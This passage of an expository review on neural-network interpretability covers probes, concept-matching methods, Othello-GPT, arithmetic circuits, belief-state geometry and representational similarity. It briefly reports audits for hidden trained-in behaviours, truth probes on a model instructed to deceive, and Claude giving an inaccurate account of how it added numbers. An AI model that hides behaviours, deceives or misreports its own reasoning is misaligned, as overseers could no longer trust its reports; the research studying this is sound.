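Tests with people would have to measure describing a feature separately from recognising it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) does this for SAE entries in image networks. Some participants described a feature in their own words, and others clicked where they expected it to appear in a new picture. Someone might be able to point to a texture without having a word for it, or confidently describe a feature as "coffee" and then misjudge whether it responds to coffins.

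An overseer may not need neurons to match human concepts perfectly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen partly by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using such neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by further training. The neurons were useful because their descriptions were good enough to choose them by, whether or not each neuron matched a concept people already had.

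## Does a network use the human concepts a probe finds in it?

Probes and similar methods start from a list of human concepts, such as "striped" or "noun", so whatever they find already has a name. But the network may not use the concepts they find, and these methods can't find a concept that isn't on the list.

### Searching with a list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the units of image networks with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. People had marked most of these concepts pixel by pixel in a large collection of photographs. For each unit, the researchers kept only the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then scored its match with a concept by dividing the area shared by these regions and the marked concept by the area covered by either or both. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels,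 the marked lamps cover 300, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/350, or 14 per cent, well above the 4 per cent required for a match.

With so many concepts on the list, some units could match by luck. To check this, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of one layer of AlexNet. The rotation preserves all the information, and a network adjusted to undo it would classify every picture as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. It would have changed little if almost any direction matched something on the list, so the drop is good evidence that the concepts line up with this layer's own units.

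A unit that matches an ordinary concept will score badly if that concept is missing from the list, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. In the first layer of one network, where the list had few suitable colours and textures, human raters accepted only 37 per cent of the method's labels for units that people could interpret. In the last layer tested, the raters accepted 71 per cent. The list also influences the labels. The method gave the label "crosswalk" to one unit that a person had described as detecting horizontal lines.

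Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users add concepts of their own. To test for stripes, a user collects pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction that points from the random side to the striped side is the concept activation vector, v. The next step is to measure how a small move along v affects the network's score h for, say, "zebra":

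S(x) = ∇h(x)·v,

where ∇h(x) lists how much the score changes with each activation for picture x. If S is positive for 85 out of 100 zebra photographs, the concept's TCAV score is 0.85. Only the sign counts, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph would score a perfect 1.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test led them to discard "dotted", which had appeared to influence "zebra".

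The method can expose mistakes in terms an expert understands. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades eye disease in people with diabetes, and found that a type of aneurysm counted towards the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more serious one. Consistent with this, the network often graded mild cases as moderate. But the researchers could test for aneurysms only because doctors already look for them.

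### Probes that memorise

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, using little information from the network. For example, suppose every word in a text is a noun or a verb. Nine tenths of the words are always one or the other, and the rest, such as "love", are each half the time. A probe can get 95 per cent right by looking up each word in a memorised list, which requires only the word's identity from the network.

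Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always count as a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

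Here are invented figures for two probes, tested on words that also appeared in training:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises every word | 95% | 100% | −5 |
| Reads a noun-or-verb direction | 94% | 55% | 39 |

Accuracy alone favours the first probe slightly, although only the second gives any evidence that the network distinguishes nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang's real results show the same problem. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but scored 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

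Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, but it doesn't show that the probe did so. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in a real sentence, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label.

A more useful control tests for the shortcut a researcher is worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model reach the right answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning helps more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states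 at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Concepts mixed with their companions

Random labels can't reveal that a probe has learned a mixture of two real properties. Suppose a probe for good service in restaurant reviews computes

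score = T + 0.5N,

where T is 1 if the service was good, N is 1 if the food was good, and both are otherwise 0. Reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5, and the others score 0 or 0.5. A cut-off of 0.75 therefore classifies every review correctly. Yet a kind word about the food moves the "service" score halfway from bad to good.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found that probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B can mix one concept with another. Klein trained service probes on reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed 90 per cent of the time, and tested them on pairs of reviews that differed only in what they said about the food. For the Qwen probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the distance between bad and good service. In a test with biographies, changing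 a person's gender moved the "surgeon or nurse" score by 9 to 42 per cent of the distance between the two occupations.

Much of the mixing came from the probes' training examples. Whether a reviewer writes "I" is unrelated to how much they liked a product, but when Klein trained probes on a sample in which the two were correlated, the probes picked up the use of "I". Most of the systematic effect disappeared with balanced samples. A probe's mistakes may therefore reflect the choice of training texts more than the network. In the restaurant test, choosing probes by their accuracy on reviews that rate food and service differently reduced the mixing and lowered overall accuracy very little.

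Better examples may not fully solve the problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave some weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour the intended concept. Removing the probe's direction from the network then also removes part of those other features.

### Removing what the probe found

If a network uses a piece of information, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

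BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
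| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly uses information about parts of speech, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. It seems not to use phrase boundaries, although probes could identify them much more accurately than the roughly 59 per cent expected from guessing. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to the damage caused by removing a property, but six is too few to establish a general rule.

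The first row is much weaker evidence than it looks. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing as many random directions was almost as harmful. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In the test above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the directions that encode the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. So BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries.

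A good removal has to be complete, leaving no trace of the concept, and selective, leaving everything else alone. (This is a different sense of selectivity from Hewitt and Liang's.) *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both from 0 to 1 and combines them as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45 overall. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but scores 0. Completeness and selectivity are hard to achieve together because a more powerful intervention tends to do more collateral damage, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. When there is such damage, the researcher can't tell whether the network's behaviour changed because of it or because the network lost the concept.

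A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, intervening on the activations for individual objects changed the answer, even though probes could barely read the total from those activations. In the final layers, probes could read the total from the activations for individual objects, but intervening on them had no effect. One plausible explanation for the middle-layer result is that each object's activations contribute to the count without containing the total, so a probe for the total would miss the information the network uses.

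### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known case of researchers probing for the wrong concept comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only sequences of square names, such as F4, and it had to predict a legal next move. Training did not include the rules, a picture of the board or the fact that the squares form a grid. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. The researchers also trained a network without any games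 that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network can't simply have memorised the games.

To test whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. On the random network, which also receives the moves, the same nonlinear probes were wrong more than 25 per cent of the time, so training must have made the board much easier to decode, and the probes' own computation can't fully explain their low error.

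Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Each illegal move included and each legal move missed counted as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network therefore used the information the probe had found, although apparently in a complicated, nonlinear form.

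*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the form was simple. Linear probes on the same network classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time.

Some algebra explains why the original question was so hard for a linear probe. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe that has access to both numbers computes a·m + b·t + c, and to answer correctly it needs

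- a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0 for the two cases in which the disc is black
- a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0 for the two cases in which it is white.

Adding the first pair gives c > 0, and adding the second gives c < 0, so no linear probe can do it. A nonlinear probe can, by multiplying the two numbers. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. A probe that recognises every empty square (53 per cent of the total) and guesses the colour of the others would be right about 76 per cent of the time, and Nanda and colleagues measured about 75 per cent for linear probes on black and white.

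The new directions also made it easier to intervene. Adding a single vector at each layer to turn "yours" into "mine" led to 0.10 errors per position, about as few as Li and colleagues' more complex method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc led to 0.02.

The network tracks the same board a person would draw, but it represents discs as "mine" and "yours". The rules treat both players alike, so with this representation the network can use the same calculation for Black's moves and White's. "Mine" and "yours" are also human concepts that any Othello player uses, but researchers had left them out of the first list of concepts. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting preconceptions onto a network, and give the example of a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravity uses this square, though it looks like an awkward version of distance.

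Othello-GPT's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a shortcut once few squares are empty. But changing the board representation late in the game still changed its moves as expected, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board representation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models and found that these also learned the layout of the board.

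### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Othello-GPT only had to make legal moves, but AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any person, so it might have developed concepts of its own. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched it for more than a hundred human concepts. Many came from the formulas that programmers wrote for Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, to rate things like king safety. Others were simple facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

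The researchers trained linear probes on every layer at many stages of the network's training. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input and on random numbers. Many concepts were hard to read from the input or the untrained network but became much easier to read as training progressed. From the tenth layer of the trained network, a probe could account for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall rating of a position. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, remained hard to read throughout training.

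McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's rating. In all 12 that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because the program finds captures by searching ahead, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account immediately. A human player would too, so here AlphaZero may be closer to the human concept of a good position than the formula that was supposed to represent it.

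McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero might still track something that merely accompanies a human concept. The two are hard to separate in chess because changing one concept in a position can change another. For example, if a queen under attack from a rook is shielding its king from that rook, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly, but this may produce a state that never occurs in real play. Probing is also limited to the concepts researchers list, so *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero without a list and tried to teach four grandmasters what it found.

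### Truth and other concepts in language models

A reliable probe for truth would be more useful than probes for grammar to someone overseeing a language model. Probes can often separate true statements from false ones, but recent experiments give reason to doubt that models use the directions these probes find.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break down a truth probe's direction in a model told either to be truthful or to deceive. The SAE features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that changed the model's behaviour. The researchers identified more of the influential features when they considered how features activated as well as their directions, but they still needed interventions to confirm them.

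*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a model produce a probe's reading and which produce the model's text. In two model families, the two sets of parts had no causal overlap. The paper concludes that knowing something and saying it are separate computations, but the lack of overlap is also consistent with the probe reading a by-product that the model never uses.

The answer also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could recover a concept's broader category, and whether changing that information inside the model changed its output. The probes recovered the category in all four models, with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9. In most settings the interventions scored between 0.35 and 0.7 on a measure of control over the output, but in Qwen3 14B they often had little effect even where the probe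 worked reasonably well.

A human concept must also apply to new cases, but truth probes only sometimes generalise to them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on seven datasets and found that they transferred poorly unless the tasks were similar. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that harder problems alone could make probes fail, even within one subject, and that performance also depended on the layer and the wording of the instructions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reports that truth probes generalised well to logically transformed statements and to question answering.

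These results may be compatible. "Paris is not in Italy" is a new statement for a probe trained on "Paris is in France", but checking it takes much the same knowledge. Checking a long calculation is a different task, and a model may represent the results of the two kinds of check differently. People use the word "true" for both, so a direction that separates true from false for only one of them isn't the human concept of truth.

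The probes could still be causing the poor transfer, since Klein showed how easily they pick up whatever accompanies a concept in their training examples. If that were the whole explanation, training on a mixture of tasks should help, because something that happens to accompany truth in one dataset is less likely to do so in the others. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, mixed training did not solve the problem, and no weighted sum of the directions from other tasks recovered the best direction for a new one. This makes it more likely that the models in that study had several narrower features where people have a single concept of truth.

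## Features that track the network's own calculation

Hardly anyone would think to probe for computational features, such as an intermediate result, so researchers have usually found them by analyzing how a network does a calculation. They have done this most thoroughly for a tiny network that does arithmetic.

### Addition on a circle

Four days after Saturday is Wednesday. With the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the sum is 5 + 4 = 9, and subtracting 7 gives 2, which is Wednesday. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate their order or size. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised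 those, but it answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

The researchers then worked out its method. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and adds two angles with the identities from school trigonometry:

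cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. Each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for the number 4. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of the number 2. The scores for all seven answers follow.

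| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Adding more frequencies widens the gap, which matters more when there are 113 candidates. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

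Each frequency needs two dimensions, so none of these features is a single direction. In the example, 1 and 6 both have a cosine of 0.62, so the cosine alone can't distinguish them.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along these directions, the predicted functions of a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 fitted a formula with a single frequency.

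Interventions also supported this account, and the evidence for it is more complete than for most claims about learned features. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

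### Different methods for the same sum

Another network can solve the same problem differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the clock and found a rival in a network whose attention step was fixed in advance. That network also places numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer, rather as a slice of pizza has a direction from the middle. The score becomes

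|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the extra factor is 0.90. For 3 + 6, which has the same answer, it is only 0.22, because the two points are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in this network's outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

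The design of the network seems to influence which method it learns. The clock needs multiplication, which attention makes easy, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU can compute. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza in parallel, and some that arranged the numbers along lines or more complex curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of recovering a number from its remainders. Both views can be right, because two networks may follow the same general plan while the quantities inside them differ. Someone who had learned to interpret one network would still have to study the other.

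Modular multiplication seemed to be a harder case, because earlier analyses found that networks used nearly every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the analyses' ordering of the numbers, which suited addition. For multiplication, the natural order comes from powers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 has an exponent. To multiply 3 by 6, one adds their exponents, 1 and 3, to get 3⁴ = 81, which leaves the same remainder as 3 × 6 = 18 when divided by 7, namely 4. With the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clean groups, showing that the network was multiplying by adding exponents on a circle.

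### Sums inside language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for the model's MLP blocks, using 30 million sparse features much like SAE entries, and tracked how those features influenced one another.

Claude ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum as near 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find out which quantities it uses.

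The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in places that don't look like arithmetic, such as astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Since volume 1 appeared in 1960, the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature seems to represent a step in addition, whatever the context, and people who have memorised their addition tables know the same step.

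Each of these features is one direction, but the numbers may lie on a curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99 in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They described each number's activations well with a straight line for its size and four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 2 distinguishes odd from even. Moving along a line while turning traces a corkscrew, so they call the shape a generalised helix. The models combine the helices for the two numbers into one for the sum, as the clock does.

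To test this in GPT-J, researchers gave the model a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted activations for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer.

| What the researchers inserted | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| the real activations | 8.34 |
| a reconstruction from the helix | 7.21 |
| a reconstruction from the main directions of variation | 6.13 |
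| a reconstruction from powers of the number | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But the helix fitted in the correct order did worse than the main directions of variation on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so these models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

The two accounts are easy to reconcile. Claude's last-digit calculation resembles the circle of 10, and its rough estimate could come from the line and the circle of 100. But the two groups studied different models, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

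### The length of a line

Lines in old emails, computer code and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model has to calculate whether the next word will fit, using the line width, the number of characters already on the line and the length of the word. It receives only tokens, with no view of the page and no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

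They found ten features that respond to overlapping ranges of character counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along one twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The curve is one-dimensional because a single number gives a position on it, but it winds through six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

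A curve can keep 150 counts distinct without making the activations for long lines enormous. It also lets the model compare two quantities by rotating one of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that a count of i characters sits at an angle of 2i degrees and a line width of k at 2k degrees. An attention head can rotate the count by 10 degrees and take the dot product, which is the cosine of 2(i + 5 − k) degrees and peaks when 5 characters remain. With 45 characters on the line, the result is 1 if the line width is 50 and 0.5 if it is 80. If counts and widths lay along straight lines instead, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the result would be larger for a width of 80 (45 × 80) than for 50 (45 × 50), even though the end of the line is further away. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that rotate the curve in this way, each by a different amount.

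Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt with a 50-character limit, the current line had 42 characters and the next word needed ten more, so the model predicted a break. The researchers could change that prediction by substituting in the average activation for a different character count. They also disrupted the prediction of a break with a kind of optical illusion, inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length. Records of changes to computer code use "@@" as a marker, and some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to it. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

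The concept behind this feature is familiar to people, since typewriters had a bell that rang a few characters before the margin. But the researchers first trained probes for the wrong quantities, as happened with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, and made progress only once a dictionary of features had shown them roughly what the model tracked. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which looks for the same mechanism in openly available models, also finds features that peak at particular positions, and reports that their automatic descriptions often miss their role in counting.

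### Beliefs about a hidden source

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and repeats this cycle forever. A reader who starts in the middle has to infer which step comes next. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has a one in two chance of being 1 in both cases. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three in four chance of being 1 in the second. A reader who remembered only the odds for the next digit could not tell the two cases apart.

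The reader's probabilities for the three steps form a belief state. It corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one step. If the machine has just printed x, the best new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

new belief in j ∝ Σ_i (old belief in i) × P(print x and move to j, starting from i).

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a network trained on the output of such a source would arrange its activations like these points. For one source with three hidden states, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats the same detail at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a small transformer on that source's output and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the triangle. The fractal appeared on a two-dimensional plane.

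Several controls supported the result. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the rest. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made all the points collapse to the centre. In a second source, different beliefs often give the same odds for the next symbol. There, distances between the activations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed differences in the next-symbol odds (R² = 0.31). These tests show that the network contains the predicted arrangement, but showing that the network uses it would require an intervention.

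*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that small transformers represent a separate probability distribution for each hidden variable, in directions at right angles to those for the others. For ten variables with three values each, these distributions fit into 20 dimensions, whereas a single joint distribution would have to cover 59,049 combinations of values.

### Unfamiliar but intelligible

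People don't add two numbers by taking cosines, and no one had a concept for a point in that fractal, so these features count against the argument that networks must share people's concepts because they do the same tasks. They don't show that networks are beyond human understanding, because mathematicians had the tools to describe each of them. Those descriptions are also more exact than most labels. A formula predicts the activation for every pair of numbers and can be wrong about any of them, whereas a label such as "coffee" can seem right after a glance at the strongest examples. Shai and colleagues' fractal is particularly convincing because the theory predicted its shape in advance.

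Freiesleben's definition counts a concept as human if at least one person can use it competently, so frequencies and belief states already qualify. That seems too broad for judging whether networks use everyday concepts, but it is the right standard for an overseer who can consult a mathematician, since the overseer would need to understand the feature, not perceive it.

These examples reflect a selection effect, though, because researchers mostly publish the calculations they manage to decode, and these ones happened to need mathematics that already existed. Multiplication looked disorganized until someone tried the right order of the numbers, and a feature that required undiscovered mathematics would look disorganized too. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

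### From toy problems to ordinary text

Modular addition is unusually easy to study because it has one rule and few enough inputs to check them all, yet Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual work. The sources that Shai and colleagues used are just as artificial. The helix and the line-length curve are less artificial, since both come from language models that learned from ordinary text, but they concern numbers and counts, for which researchers know the right answer and the natural order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which maps how language models' predictions lie along curved surfaces, is also limited to numerical settings, and notes that a continuous scale is harder to find for things people describe in words.

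In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added one of eight unrelated SAE directions to the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B at every token as it wrote ordinary prose. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one switched to one of its two neighbours after about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights only on the resulting text. A probe could identify the active direction from the new transformer's activations 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer given the exact process that generated the text.

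Most of that success didn't depend on the ring. A control network scored 52 per cent after training on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. The ring showed up more clearly in the average activations for the eight states. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a circle, the true one fitted the network best, while in the control networks it didn't stand out. The circle accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation between the averages, and a plot of the two main directions of variation didn't show it. So a network can learn a shape from the way a hidden variable changes over time, even while learning the rest of the language, though someone who didn't know what to look for could easily miss it.

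In natural text, nobody knows the hidden variables in advance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE entries whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, and selected 13 of them. In five of the 13, the position within the shape predicted the model's next token better than any single entry did, as expected of a belief state. The paper is inconsistent about whether one of three random comparison groups also passed this test.

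Only one of the five groups also passed a steering test. Its six entries seem to track grammatical person, with corners for text about other people, text about the writer and text that addresses the reader. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36, and a judge model couldn't reliably recognise text from the third corner. Levinson treats the finding as preliminary. If it holds up, the corners will match standard grammatical categories, with mixtures between them that grammars don't name.

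## Do networks become more alike, and more like people?

Decoding the features of a single network is slow, so researchers can't compare dozens of networks feature by feature, and they can't list a person's features at all. Instead, they compare which things each network or person treats as similar. The degree to which these similarities match between two systems is called their representational alignment.

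### Three ways to compare similarity

A researcher can compare a network with a person by making a similarity matrix for each, which is a table with one number for every pair of objects. The network's number is usually the dot product of its activation vectors for the two objects, while the person's might be a similarity rating from 1 to 9. The correlation between the two tables measures how closely the network and the person agree.

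A nearest-neighbour measure uses only the order of the similarities between objects. For each object, it lists the k most similar objects according to each system and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is that count divided by k, averaged over all objects, and ranges from 0 to 1.

In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. A network's choice is the object left over after pairing the two it represents as most similar. The third object can change how the other two are compared. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine.

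Here are invented similarities between four objects: a cherry, a strawberry, a grey spanner and a grey saw. System A compares them by use, and system B by colour.

| Pair | A | B | B, with a lime instead of the strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry and strawberry | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| cherry and spanner | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| cherry and saw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| strawberry and spanner | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| strawberry and saw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
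| spanner and saw | 8 | 9 | 9 |

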